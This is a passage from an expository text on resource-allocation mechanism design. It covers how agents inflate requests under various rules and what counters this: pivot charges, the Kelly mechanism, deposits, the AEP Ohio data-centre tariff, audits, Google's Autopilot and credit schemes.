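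### Rivals, false identities and repeated rounds

The proof of truthfulness also assumes that an agent cares only about its own allocation. Furuhata, Perrussel and Zhang point out in *Mechanism Design for Capacity Allocation under Price Competition* that each retailer in Cachon and Lariviere's model has a local monopoly. When retailers share customers, as in Liu's model, even the uniform rule can reward inflated orders.

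Suppose a strong retailer can charge $130 minus $1 for every unit the two retailers sell in total, and a weak one can charge $100 minus the same amount. Both pay $10 per unit. With unlimited supply, the strong retailer would order 50 units and the weak one 20, for profits of $2,500 and $400. A capacity of 72 is enough to fill both orders. But if the weak retailer orders 36 instead of 20, the uniform rule gives each retailer 36. The weak retailer's profit rises to $648 and the strong one's falls to $1,728. Total sales rise by two units, so prices fall by only $2, but the strong retailer loses 14 units of sales to its rival. With these numbers, Liu's formula implies that honest orders are an equilibrium only when capacity exceeds 80.

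An agent can also exploit the uniform rule by pretending to be several agents. If one of the large buyers in the opening example places two orders for 30 under different names, the ceiling falls to about 27, and the buyer gets 53 units instead of 40. If it places three orders for 20, it gets the full 60 and the other large buyer gets 20. Sprumont's theorem doesn't cover this because it assumes a fixed set of agents. Splitting an order doesn't help under the proportional rule, since three orders for 20 have the same weight as one order for 60. An allocator that uses the uniform rule therefore needs to know which requests come from the same owner and apply one ceiling to their combined total.

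Repetition creates problems even when each round uses a truthful rule. If the small buyer can store surplus units for later rounds, it has the same reason to ask for 30 as before. Applying max-min fairness separately in each round can also become unfair over time, because it ignores past allocations. Fikioris and colleagues find that a version that evens out users' totals across rounds is no longer truthful. With a single resource, users still can't gain by asking for too much, but they can gain by asking for too little now and receiving more later. This can increase a user's total useful allocation by at most half. To be sure of any gain, the user would have to know everyone's future demands, and a wrong guess could leave it worse off than honesty would.

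## Prices, deposits and purchase commitments

The uniform rule stops working when surplus units have some value to an agent, and it can't allocate units where they are worth most. Charging agents can help with both problems, because an agent that pays for what its request takes from others has a reason not to ask for units it barely needs.

### Charging for the harm to others

The *pivot charge*, also called the Clarke charge, makes each agent pay for the value that its participation takes from the other agents. Suppose three agents want the same GPU-day and value it at $10, $7 and $3. The allocator gives it to the highest bidder. Without that agent, the GPU-day would have gone to the agent that values it at $7, so the winner pays $7. The losers pay nothing, because the others would have done no better without them.

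The agent that values the GPU-day at $7 could bid $11 and beat the agent that values it at $10, but it would then pay $10 for something worth $7 to it. The $10 agent pays $7 whether it bids $10 or $1,000, so exaggerating gains it nothing. If it bid $6 in the hope of a lower price, it would lose the auction and miss a $3 gain.

The charge also works for goods that an allocator can divide. In an earlier example, each retailer's first missing unit cost it $1, the second $2, and so on. The most profitable division of 100 units was 7, 47 and 46, but the small retailer could get all 20 units it needed by claiming to need 40. With a pivot charge, this lie loses money:

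| Small retailer's report | Units it gets | Loss it avoids | Charge | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (honest) | 7 | $119 | $86 | $33 |
| 40 | 20 | $210 | $310 | −$100 |

Without the small retailer, the two large ones would each be ten units short and lose $110 between them. The small retailer's honest request raises their losses to $196, so the small retailer pays the $86 difference. Its false request raises their losses to $420.

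Under this charge, an agent does best by reporting its value truthfully. After paying, it is left with its own value plus the value everyone else receives, minus what the others would have had without it, an amount the agent can't influence. The allocator chooses the division with the highest total reported value, so if the agent reports truthfully, that division is also the best one for the agent.

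Economists call the general scheme the VCG mechanism, after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, who developed it between 1961 and 1973. It avoids the conflict between honesty and total profit described in the previous section, but each agent has to report what every possible quantity would be worth to it, which is much more information than an order form provides.

### Paying what one bids

In the 1990s the mathematician Frank Kelly proposed a simpler scheme for sharing the capacity of communication networks. In the *Kelly mechanism*, each agent chooses how much to pay and gets a share of capacity equal to its share of the total payments. This is the proportional rule with payments in place of requests. An agent can still get more capacity by bidding more, but it has to pay the full amount it bids.

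Suppose the allocator can split the GPU-day into hours, and half a day is worth half as much to each agent as a full day. In the Nash equilibrium, the agent that values a full day at $10 bids $2.42 and gets 59% of the day. The agent that values it at $7 bids $1.70 and gets 41%. The price of a full day is the sum of the bids, $4.12, so the third agent, which values it at $3, bids nothing.

The agent with a value of $10 could buy more time for less than that time is worth to it, but it holds back because a higher bid would also raise the price of the hours it already gets. An agent that values the whole resource at v stops raising its bid when v × (1 − its share) equals the price. The Kelly mechanism therefore limits inflation, but it isn't truthful, because agents large enough to affect the price bid too little.

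The equilibrium in this example produces $8.76 of value, while giving the whole day to the top agent would have produced $10. Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that the loss cannot exceed 25%, as long as each extra unit is worth no more to an agent than the one before. The loss approaches 25% when, for instance, one agent values the whole resource at $1 and many small agents value it at 50 cents each. The small agents bid the price up to about 50 cents, the large agent buys only half the resource, and the total value is 75 cents. The bound doesn't cover tasks that are worthless unless finished, because their last unit is worth more than all the earlier ones.

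### A flat fee for each unit requested

Under the proportional rule, a fee for every unit requested, delivered or not, keeps requests from growing without limit, but it doesn't necessarily make them honest. Take the three buyers who need 20, 60 and 60 units of a capacity of 100, and suppose a useful unit is worth $1. If a buyer requests r and the others request S, one more requested unit brings it about

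100 × S / (r + S)²

extra units. For a large buyer with honest rivals, this is 100 × 80 / 140², or about 0.41. A fee of 41 cents therefore removes its reason to inflate.

No single fee makes all three buyers honest, because the small buyer gains more from inflating its request, which makes up less of the total. If its rivals are honest, requesting one more unit than it needs gets it another 0.61 units. At a fee of 41 cents, it still asks for 30 units, which gets it all 20 it needs. A fee of 61 cents would stop it from inflating, but at that fee a large buyer with honest rivals would ask for only about 34 of the 60 units it needs.

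The table shows where requests settle when all three buyers adjust to one another.

| Fee per unit requested | Equilibrium requests | Total requested | Allocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 60, 120, 120 | 300 | 20, 40, 40 |
| $0.40 | 30, 60, 60 | 150 | 20, 40, 40 |
| $0.60 | 20, 40, 40 | 100 | 20, 40, 40 |

The uniform rule would produce the same allocations without a fee. Here the buyers pay $60 in total at every fee in the table, because halving the fee doubles their requests. A higher fee only improves the supplier's information, and only up to a point. At 40 cents, total requests are close to the true need of 140, but at 60 cents they equal capacity, so the supplier sees no sign of a shortage. To choose the right fee, the supplier has to know what a unit is worth to its buyers, and it may not know this.

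### Deposits, minimum payments and limits on cancellation

A *deposit* is a fee that a buyer gets back if it goes through with its order. Suppose a supplier holds $100 per unit for a year, and the buyer could have earned 8% on the money. A buyer that takes delivery loses $8 per unit, while one that cancels and forfeits the deposit loses $108. The charge therefore falls mainly on phantom orders, unlike a flat fee, which honest and dishonest buyers pay alike. If the supplier also refunds the deposit on cancellation, both buyers lose $8, and the deposit no longer penalizes phantom orders more than real ones.

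A *take-or-pay clause* requires a buyer to pay for a minimum quantity even if it takes less. A buyer that uses everything it ordered pays nothing extra. If the minimum is 85% of each order, the chip buyer that needed 1,000 chips but ordered 1,000 from each of three suppliers would have to pay for 1,700 it doesn't want.

If the minimum applies only to what the supplier agrees to deliver, the clause, like a ban on cancellations, does little to deter a buyer from inflating its request just enough to offset a cut. Closing this gap would require applying the minimum to the request itself, but an honest buyer would then have to pay for units the supplier never sent.

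A minimum purchase below 100% of the order also lets buyers exaggerate somewhat for free. With an 85% minimum, a buyer that will use 850 units can order 1,000 at no extra cost. This slack may be deliberate, since an honest buyer can't forecast its use exactly.

### Requests to connect data centres to the power grid

American electric utilities have begun to impose all these charges on data centres. A developer that wants power quickly may not know which utility can supply it first, so it may ask several to connect the same project. It may also ask before it is sure that it will build anything. Utilities don't usually divide power among new customers in proportion to their requests, so a developer that asks for too much does so to secure a place, like the chip buyers who placed duplicate orders.

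AEP Ohio, a utility that serves Columbus and other parts of Ohio, told its regulator that it had received inquiries and preliminary requests for more than 30 gigawatts. According to Power Magazine, these came from over 50 customers at over 90 sites. AEP's existing Ohio customers together use 8 to 10.5 gigawatts at peak.

In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, in PUCO (2025), ordered AEP Ohio to introduce a separate tariff for data centres, noting the risk that other customers would pay for underused power lines. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets out the terms for new sites of 25 megawatts or more:

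- A developer must control the site and pay a study fee of $10,000 to $100,000, depending on the size of the request.
- If it cancels, or delays by more than a year, before the connection is ready, it must repay the full cost of what AEP Ohio has built for it.
- Once connected, it pays for a minimum level of demand, which for large sites is 85% of the capacity it contracted for.
- The contract runs for up to 12 years, made up of a period of at most four years in which demand builds up and eight more years. The customer can leave early only after the fifth of those eight years, by paying three years of minimum charges.

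WYSU (2025) gives the example of a data centre that asks for 1,000 megawatts and has to pay for at least 850, even if it doesn't use them. This minimum payment discourages both extra requests and larger ones. The study fee also discourages extra requests, but it stops rising at 100 megawatts. A developer pays $100,000 whether it asks for 100 megawatts or 1,000, so the fee doesn't discourage it from asking for the larger amount.

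The tariff also addresses two tactics that a simple minimum charge wouldn't prevent. AEP Ohio adds up new demand from companies with a common owner when it calculates the minimum charge, so a developer can't lower the charge by splitting a request among subsidiaries. A customer with too much capacity can ask AEP Ohio to transfer up to a quarter of it to another data centre, but both must attest that no money was paid beyond certain costs. This makes it harder to reserve capacity to resell at a profit.

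### How much the Ohio tariff reduced requests

AEP's *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025), a presentation to the regional grid operator PJM, reports that developers had paid for studies of projects totalling 13.0 gigawatts by 8 September 2025. This confirms the widely reported figure of 13 gigawatts. However, AEP gives the original queue as 38 gigawatts, which makes the fall 66%, while most reports give 30 gigawatts, which makes it 57%.

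Requests fell again when AEP Ohio presented contracts. Developers signed for only 5,642 megawatts, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). AEP Ohio said the tariff had filtered out speculative projects, as designed.

The fall from 30 to 13 gigawatts is weak evidence for this, because the figures measure different things. The 30 gigawatts included inquiries that cost nothing to make, some from companies that may never have made a plan. AEP Ohio also paused new requests from data centres in March 2023, as Utility Dive reported, and did not lift the pause until the tariff was in place more than two years later. Some developers with real projects had probably gone elsewhere by then.

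The requirement to control a site may have removed projects that could easily have paid the fee. The number of sites fell from over 90 to 36, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks*, but the average request per site rose from roughly 330 megawatts to 360. One would expect this from a study fee that stops rising at 100 megawatts, although a site requirement would have the same effect.

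The fall from 13.0 to 5.6 gigawatts is more informative. These developers already controlled a site and had paid a fee, and the fall happened within months, after they saw the minimum payments they would owe. But a withdrawal doesn't prove that the request was false. The developers had also seen their service plans. AEP expected the new projects to begin drawing power only in 2031, so a developer that needed it sooner had good reason to leave. The charges could also have made a real project unprofitable.

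AEP's critics dispute that the tariff corrected anything. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the tariff in the state's supreme court, told The Marietta Times that AEP had never used the 30-gigawatt figure for planning and had not reduced the forecast it gives PJM. New Project Media reported that AEP would now use the lower figure for transmission planning. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since AEP proposed the tariff and the association's energy group had backed a rival settlement with Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

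In its September forecast, AEP counted as future demand 85% of the 13.0 gigawatts requested by developers who had paid fees of up to $100,000, or 11.1 gigawatts. Applying the same 85% to the contracts that developers later signed gives 4.8 gigawatts. An allocator that trusted every request backed by this small fee would have planned for more than twice the demand that developers would commit to pay for.

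### The rules of 2026

On 18 June 2026 FERC, the federal energy regulator, ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or change their rules for large power users. According to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026), FERC asked PJM to explain why its rules required neither a non-refundable application fee nor financial commitments, or other proof of readiness, that grow at each stage of a study. FERC also wants applicants to disclose similar requests they have pending. Disclosure targets duplicate requests directly, whereas a fee deters them only if it exceeds the value of an extra place in the queue.

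Under the orders, large users would also sign agreements to pay for upgrades. FERC suggested basing the minimum contribution on the megawatts requested. Users would also have to provide financial security. White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* explains that this is meant to solve the "no-show" problem, in which other customers pay for power lines built for a data centre that never appears.

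Grid operators filed their proposals in November. PJM's proposal would study requests from large users and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). In October the Department of Energy had urged PJM to go further (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). The department wants PJM to be able to track whether each project is delayed, reduced or cancelled, so that PJM can assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible.

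Ohio has moved closer to charging customers for the harm they do to others. The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026) describes an August order that requires data centres to tell AEP Ohio when they plan to use more electricity. AEP Ohio then buys the extra energy separately and charges the data centre the full cost, so that its demand does not raise other customers' default rate.

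The Texas grid operator has a much larger queue, with 438 gigawatts of requests in June, according to Utility Dive, and about 474 by August. Experts told Utility Dive that a substantial part might be speculative or duplicative. A Texas law requires a study fee of at least $100,000 and disclosure of similar requests elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. A draft rule described in Mondaq's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* would add a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt. Because this fee would rise with the size of the request, asking for 1,000 megawatts would cost $50 million, 500 times the study fee in Ohio.

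### Recent designs for computing

A shared computer system has to decide on requests in seconds, often without information about what else will arrive. Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, designed a truthful rule for this setting. Each task arrives with a report of its value, running time and need for each resource, and a neural network immediately accepts or rejects it. The design restricts the network so that reporting a higher value can never reduce a task's chance of acceptance, and reporting a longer running time or a larger need can never increase it. The price of an accepted task is the lowest reported value at which the network would have accepted it.

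Suppose a task is worth $10 to its owner and needs four GPUs, and the network would accept it at any value above $6. The owner pays that $6 threshold. If the owner claims to need six GPUs, the threshold can only stay the same or rise, perhaps to $9. If the owner claims to need two, the threshold may fall, but the task won't finish and the owner still has to pay. Shortage gaming doesn't arise, because the system grants each request in full or not at all.

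In a simulation with four resources, the rule achieved 97.8% of an upper limit on total value that assumes knowledge of all future tasks, compared with 89.0% for first come, first served. The proof of truthfulness assumes that owners can't choose when their tasks arrive and that an unfinished task is worth nothing.

Repeated allocation creates another opportunity to lie. A system with a long-term budget often keeps an internal price for each resource and raises it after heavy use, so an agent can misreport now to change later prices. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) describes simulations in which learning agents learned to exploit this. Its solution holds the internal price fixed for long stretches, combines it with a payment based on the pivot charge, and adds occasional random rounds in which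 an agent loses by lying. The paper proves that nearly truthful reporting is then an equilibrium. The total value lost grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so with 100 times as many rounds, the average loss per round falls to about a tenth.

*Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (Lovén, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) applies the pivot charge to AI agents that buy services from one another. These services often depend on shared resources. The allocator can find the best allocation quickly if any two groups of services that depend on the same resource are either separate or nested. If two groups partly overlap, a fast method may miss the best allocation. In simulations, one such overlap caused errors in 14.7% of rounds under heavy load, and honesty was no longer always an agent's best strategy. The pivot charge makes honesty best only because the allocator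 finds the allocation with the highest reported value. When the allocator misses it, an agent may gain by lying to steer the allocator to a better one.

### Who feels the charge

All these designs assume that whoever makes the request minds paying. But an AI agent may be spending someone else's money, and if it ignores the cost, a fee of 41 cents per unit won't change its request. The fee may still lead the company that runs the agent to change the agent's instructions.

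A fixed budget can make the charge matter even to such an agent, because tokens or credits it spends on an inflated request are no longer available for the rest of its task. But the budget has to be tight enough to run out, and whoever sets it needs some idea of what the task requires. If the agent can ask for a larger budget, it may inflate that request instead.

Charges also favour requesters with more money. Suppose one agent's task is worth $20 to its user, and a second agent's task is worth $50 to a user who can spend only $10. The first agent bids $20 and the second bids $10, so the first wins the GPU-day and pays $10. Neither agent has exaggerated, but the GPU-day has gone to the less valuable task.

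The Ohio tariff shows how a deposit can add to this advantage. Most data-centre customers must provide security worth half their minimum charges over the whole contract. AEP Ohio waives this for a customer with a strong credit rating and more than ten times the required amount in cash. The waiver is reasonable when the aim is to protect against unpaid bills, but it makes reserving capacity cheapest for the companies that can most easily afford to reserve too much.

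An allocator can avoid differences in wealth by giving every agent the same number of credits, which buy only shares of the resource. Agents then have to save credits for the tasks that matter most, so credits must keep their value between rounds. Dai and colleagues note that schemes for repeated allocation without money usually need stronger assumptions than their own scheme does, such as that the allocator already knows how agents' values are distributed, has fixed each agent's fair share, or can verify what agents report.

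## Audits, measured use and the record of past requests

An allocator that can check requests doesn't have to charge for them. An *audit* checks, after the request, what the agent needed or what it did with its allocation. Audits take time and money, so an allocator usually checks only some requests and relies on a penalty to deter agents from inflating the rest.

### How large the penalty has to be

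Suppose an agent gains g by inflating its request and the allocator audits each request with probability a. An agent caught inflating loses the gain and pays a penalty F. The inflated request then earns g with probability 1 − a and costs F with probability a. Honesty is at least as good if

F ≥ g × (1 − a) / a.

If the allocator audits half of all requests, the penalty only has to equal the gain from misreporting. The penalty must be nine times the gain if it audits one request in ten, and 99 times the gain if it audits one in 100.

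In the opening example, under the proportional rule, a buyer that needs 60 units gets 43 by ordering honestly and 60 by ordering 120, a gain of 17. If the supplier audits one order in ten, deterring the inflated order takes a penalty worth about 154 units on top of the lost gain. Confiscating the buyer's whole allocation takes away only 43 units beyond that gain, which is enough only if the supplier audits at least two orders in seven. If it audits fewer, it could also exclude the buyer from future rounds. Excluding it from four rounds would be enough, since each is worth 43 units to an honest buyer, but only if the buyer expects to come back and can't return under another name.

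Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose one in ten of the honest agents they check looks guilty. Because honest agents then risk the penalty too, deterring lies at an audit rate of one in ten requires a penalty of ten times the gain from lying, up from nine. If the allocator saves money by auditing only one request in 100, the penalty has to be 110 times the gain. The average loss to honest agents hardly changes, but far fewer of them are penalized, and each loses 11 times as much.

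### Choosing which requests to check

An allocator can do better than checking at random by using the requests to decide when a check is worthwhile. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) found the best way to do this when several agents want one indivisible good and nobody can pay. Each agent knows how much the allocator would gain by giving it the good. The allocator can learn this only through a check, which uses resources but always reveals the truth.

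Suppose two agents want the same GPU-day. The value to the allocator of giving it to either agent is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10, and checking an agent's claim costs 80 cents. If the allocator picks an agent at random, it gets $5 of value on average. If it always checks the higher claim and awards the day only if that claim is true, both agents will be honest. The allocator then gets $6.67 on average, or $5.87 after paying for the check.

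The best rule picks one agent as the *favoured agent* and gives it the day without a check unless the other agent claims a value above $4. In that case, the allocator checks the higher of the two claims and gives the day to the agent that made it if the claim is true. This rule brings $6.08 on average, and the allocator pays for a check only 60% of the time.

Neither agent can gain by lying. If the second agent's value is below $4, the favoured agent gets the day whatever it says. If the second agent's value is higher, the winner always faces a check. The threshold is $4 because the benefit of a check equals its cost at that value. Choosing the better of the two agents then brings $5.80 on average, which is 80 cents more than giving the day to the favoured agent unchecked.

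Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that every optimal rule has this form or is a random mixture of such rules. *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) later gave a simpler proof that the best rule uses a threshold. The allocator should favour an agent that is expensive to check, is likely to have a high value, or has a predictable value, because checking it costs more or reveals less. The favoured agent may still rarely win. In one of the 2014 paper's examples, it gets the good just over 1% of the time. Its rival nearly always clears the threshold, and the allocator then compares the agents' values minus the cost of checking them. The favoured agent is so expensive to check that it always loses this comparison, even though it may well be the more valuable one.

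The rule works only if the allocator keeps checking claims, because agents would soon start lying if the checks stopped. Every check confirms an honest claim while the rule is in force, so the checks look like wasted money.

### When the allocator can take back only part of the gain

The allocator may learn the truth only after an agent has used some of what it received. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies this case. In the model, the allocator always learns the winner's true value afterwards, at no cost, but can take away only a fraction c of what the winner gained. The fraction can also represent the probability that the allocator catches a liar and takes back the whole gain.

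If the highest claim always wins, the penalty doesn't deter false claims. An agent with a low value has almost no chance of winning honestly, so it does better to claim the maximum and keep whatever the penalty leaves. Agents with middling values then have to do the same, and eventually everyone claims the maximum and the allocator chooses at random. To prevent this, an honest low claim must have at least 1 − c times the highest claim's chance of winning.

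Suppose three agents want the GPU-day, values again range evenly from $0 to $10, and the allocator can take back three quarters of a liar's gain. Under the best rule, the allocator asks each agent only whether its value is above $6.67. Agents that say yes go on a shortlist, and each of the others has about a 7% chance of joining it. The allocator then draws the winner at random from the shortlist, or from all three agents if the shortlist is empty. An agent that says yes wins two thirds of the time, while one that says no wins one sixth of the time. An agent with a value below $6.67 that lied would also win two thirds of the time but would keep only a quarter of its gain, so on average it would gain exactly as much as it would from an honest one-sixth chance.

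The allocator gets $6.67 of value on average, compared with $5 from a random choice. Adding agents wouldn't raise this average, because more competition reduces a low-value agent's chance of winning honestly, and the allocator has to restore that chance to keep the agent honest. With ten agents, the allocator could get $9.09 if it had full information, but with this penalty it would still get $6.67. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk prove that this kind of shortlist is best whenever there are enough agents. With fewer agents, the allocator does better by letting them claim any value between a floor and a ceiling and choosing the highest claim.

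In both versions, an allocator that can't punish lies severely has to limit how much an agent's claim affects that agent's chances.

### Unused allocations and faked use

Checking how much of its allocation an agent used is usually easier than checking how much it needed, but it can make an honest agent look dishonest. The honest agent described earlier requests 2 million tokens but uses only 1 million in half of its runs, so one such run is no evidence against it. Ten in a row would be evidence, because an honest agent would have only about a one in a thousand chance of producing them. An allocator therefore needs a record of many similar tasks before it can treat unused allocation as a sign that an agent inflates its requests.

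Penalising agents for what they leave unused also gives them a reason to use it up. An agent that has 2 million tokens and needs 1 million could use the rest to reread files. Bai and colleagues found that coding agents already reopen and re-edit the same files in their most expensive runs, so deliberate waste would be hard to distinguish from ordinary inefficiency.

Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could guarantee a certain level of utilisation, such as 80%. Some users added busy-loops (instructions that keep a processor running without doing anything useful) to their programs. The company wanted to reward users who needed the machines, but its rule also rewarded users who kept processors busy with useless work.

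The users mentioned earlier who ran map jobs in slots meant for reduce jobs exploited a different weakness. They were doing real work, so checking whether the slots were busy would not have exposed them. The allocator would have had to check what kind of work was running.

A scheduler designed to maximize use of the whole cluster can also reward false requests. In another of Ghodsi and colleagues' examples, two users share 100 processors and 100 gigabytes of memory, and every task needs 1 processor and 2 gigabytes. If both users are honest, each can run 25 tasks, and half the processors stay idle. If one user claims to need 2 processors per task, its tasks appear to use the cluster more fully, so the scheduler gives them priority. That user could then run 50 tasks while the other runs none.

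The allocator could measure what each task consumes instead of asking the user, but the user could add a busy-loop to occupy the second processor. The allocator therefore still needs a rule that gives users no reason to misrepresent their needs. Under dominant resource fairness, a user gains no more by wasting resources to raise its measured need than by lying about it.

### Replacing requests with observed use

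Many supercomputers ask users how long a job will run and stop it when that time is up. A user who expects a job to take six hours may ask for 12, because a job stopped just before the end can lose all its work. Asking for too much time can delay the job, since a scheduler can fit a short job into a gap where a long one would have to wait. A padded estimate may therefore be a safety margin, unrelated to competition with other users.

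Google's internal cloud has the same problem with memory. In *Autopilot*, Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) explain that users set a limit on the processing power and memory that each task may use. A task that exceeds its processor limit may slow down, and one that exceeds a strict memory limit stops, so users ask for too much. In one month of records from a Google cluster, average memory utilisation was only 50%.

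Google had already tried charging users for what they reserved rather than what they used, and counting reservations against a fixed quota. Rzadca and colleagues report that both measures helped only to a limited extent, because a user usually loses far more by running out than they would save by reserving less. The same is true of the agent in the earlier example, which loses $5 of work if it runs out and pays $1 per million unused tokens. A charge can discourage pure inflation and still leave a sensible safety margin almost unchanged.

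Google therefore built Autopilot, a system that sets the limits itself. It continually records what each job uses and gives more weight to recent use. For memory, an observation loses half its weight every 48 hours. The limits rise quickly when use increases and fall slowly when it drops, so a brief lull doesn't leave a job short. One version runs many forecasting rules and picks the one that would have worked best on the job's past use.

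When people set the limits, jobs left 46% of their reservation unused, compared with 23% under Autopilot. At those rates, a job that uses 54 gigabytes would reserve 100 under a person's limit and about 70 under Autopilot's. The number of jobs severely affected by running out of memory also fell by a factor of ten. By 2020, jobs under Autopilot accounted for over 48% of the resources used across Google's machines.

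Waste and failures both fell under Autopilot, which suggests that much of the excess in people's requests was error, with too much memory for some jobs and too little for others. If people had simply been trading waste against the risk of running out, cutting the waste would have caused more failures. The comparison isn't perfect, because many users chose whether to put their jobs under Autopilot, and the two groups of jobs may have differed in other ways.

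Autopilot also had unusually favourable conditions. Google's jobs often run for months, so there is plenty of past use to learn from, whereas a new kind of task has none. Autopilot's users work for the same company and pay for what they reserve, so they have little reason to waste memory just to raise their limits. Users competing for free capacity would have more reason to do so.

A later Google project, described in *Take it to the Limit* (Bashir, Deng and colleagues, 2021), left requests unchanged but allocated capacity by predicting the highest combined use of all the tasks on a machine. If ten tasks each reserve ten processors but are predicted to use at most 60 between them, the scheduler can promise some of the other 40 to new tasks. Users could still pad their requests, but the padding wasted less capacity. On machines running Google's own workloads, the method raised usable processor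 capacity by 10–16% compared with honouring every reservation in full.

### Records that agents can influence

An allocator that remembers past requests might discount an agent's next request by the share it used last time. Suppose an agent asks for 100 units and uses 50, so the allocator decides to fill only half of its next request. If the agent still wants 100 units available, to keep a safety margin, it will ask for 200. It gets 100 and again uses 50, which is a quarter of what it requested, so next time it will ask for 400. The correction makes the agent's requests double each round, even though it wants the same 100 units every time and has no rivals.

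The allocator can avoid this by ignoring requests and using another record, such as past sales. Car makers call allocation by past sales "turn and earn", but it gives dealers a reason to increase their sales instead of their orders.

For example, suppose two dealers each sell 50 cars in a quiet month, and the manufacturer will divide 100 cars between them next month in proportion to those sales. If one dealer sells one more car now, its share rises from 50 to about 50.5. If each car brings a profit of $2,000 in the busy month, the extra half car is worth about $990, so the dealer comes out ahead if it loses less than that on the extra sale. But if both dealers do this, their shares stay the same and each has lost money on the extra sale. The manufacturer still sells more cars in the quiet month, which helps explain why allocating by past sales can benefit the supplier at the retailers' expense.

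Past sales are also a poor guide when needs change. They understate what a dealer in a growing town needs and overstate what one in a declining town needs. The incentive to inflate the record could also arise inside a company that bases each department's computing budget on last year's use. A department that expects to need more next year could run pointless jobs in December.

### Credits for unused shares

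A credit scheme rewards agents for what they leave for others. In the model in *Credit Fairness*, each agent contributes a fixed number of units to a shared pool every round, but its need varies. The paper illustrates why applying the uniform rule separately in each round is unfair with an example of three agents that each contribute one unit per round and need six units in total over three rounds. The table compares the uniform rule with LendRecoup, the paper's proposed credit scheme.

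| Agent | Needs in the three rounds | Uniform rule | LendRecoup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 (total 4) | 1.5, 1.5, 0 (total 3) |
| Second | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 (total 4) | 1.5, 1.5, 0 (total 3) |
| Third | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 1 (total 1) | 0, 0, 3 (total 3) |

Under LendRecoup, an agent earns one credit for each unit it lends and loses one for each unit it borrows. In a shortage, each agent has first claim to its own contribution, plus its credits or minus its debt. The third agent lends two units over the first two rounds, so it can claim three units in the last round. The other agents have each borrowed one unit by then, so they have no claim left.

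The scheme guarantees that over time no honest agent gets less useful capacity than it would have had by keeping its own units. It also discourages agents from taking units they barely need. If an agent must spend a credit to take a surplus unit worth a tenth as much as a useful one, it does better to save the credit for a useful unit later. But credits can't solve that problem completely. *Credit Fairness* cites an earlier proof that when surplus units have some value, no rule that allocates round by round can be both efficient and truthful.

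Credits give agents a new way to gain by lying, even when units beyond their needs are worthless to them. The paper proves that no anonymous rule can be truthful, efficient and *credit fair*, which roughly means that agents who have lent units get priority in recovering them. In the proof, an agent needs one unit in the first of five rounds but claims to need nothing. It loses that unit, then gains half a unit in the second round and a whole unit in the fifth, so its total rises from 4 to 4.5.

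As with the rules that even out totals across rounds, the agent gains by asking for too little, but it has to foresee everyone's needs to be sure of gaining. LendRecoup does prevent an agent from gaining in a round by lying in that round.

The paper also simulated 50 agents over 500 rounds, using 2011 records of processor requests from a Google cluster. Under LendRecoup, no agent did worse than it would have on its own. Under Karma, an earlier credit scheme, about 36% of agents did worse, though the worst-off agent lost only about 4% on average. The simulation treated the recorded requests as true needs, but Google's users tended to pad their requests. The results therefore show how well the schemes share what users asked for, which may differ from what they needed.

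### When each agent comes only once

An agent that makes only one request has no use for credits and no record of past requests to protect. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the charity GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment within three weeks and allocated supplies according to what health facilities said they needed. A US government watchdog reported concerns that states may have requested more than they needed.

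*Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) studies an allocator that visits agents one at a time and has to decide how much to give each one before hearing from the next. The allocator knows only how likely different needs are, and it can't charge agents or audit them. It wants to avoid leaving any agent with a small fraction of its need. An agent gains from each unit up to its need and loses something on each unit beyond it.

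The paper proves that every truthful rule in this model amounts to letting each agent pick its favorite from a menu of quantities. The simplest menu is a cap, which fills any request up to a limit. When agents mind leftovers only slightly, a cap is often the best choice. The paper proves this for two agents, under a condition on how likely different needs are.

When surplus units greatly reduce an agent's payoff, the allocator can do better by leaving a gap in the amounts it offers than by only setting a cap. In one example, scaled up here so that needs range from 0 to 100 units, the allocator has 45 units for two agents, and each surplus unit lowers the first agent's payoff by ten times as much as a useful unit raises it. The best cap for the first agent is about 17 units, but the allocator does slightly better by offering either any amount up to 7.1 units or exactly 17.6. An agent that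 needs 15 units will take 7.1, because taking 17.6 would leave it with 2.6 surplus units. The gap saves units for the second agent, whose need is usually large.

Salamat and colleagues also simulated 1,440 scenarios with three agents to measure how much an allocator loses by wrongly assuming that agents are honest. They scored each outcome by a measure based on the lowest fraction of need that any agent receives. The loss was greatest at intermediate scarcity, averaging 36.4 percentage points when supply was 40% of expected total need and 34.0 points when it was 60%. When supply is very low, the allocator limits everyone so tightly that agents gain little by exaggerating, and when supply is plentiful, it fills every request anyway.

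Switching to the best truthful rule recovered part of the loss. When agents minded leftovers only slightly, the average gain across all supply levels was 12.0 points if needs were fairly predictable and 7.9 points if they varied widely. Truthful rules help less when needs vary widely because they sometimes have to give an agent more than it needs, and those extra units could have gone to a later agent with a very large need.

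## AI agents asking for compute and attention

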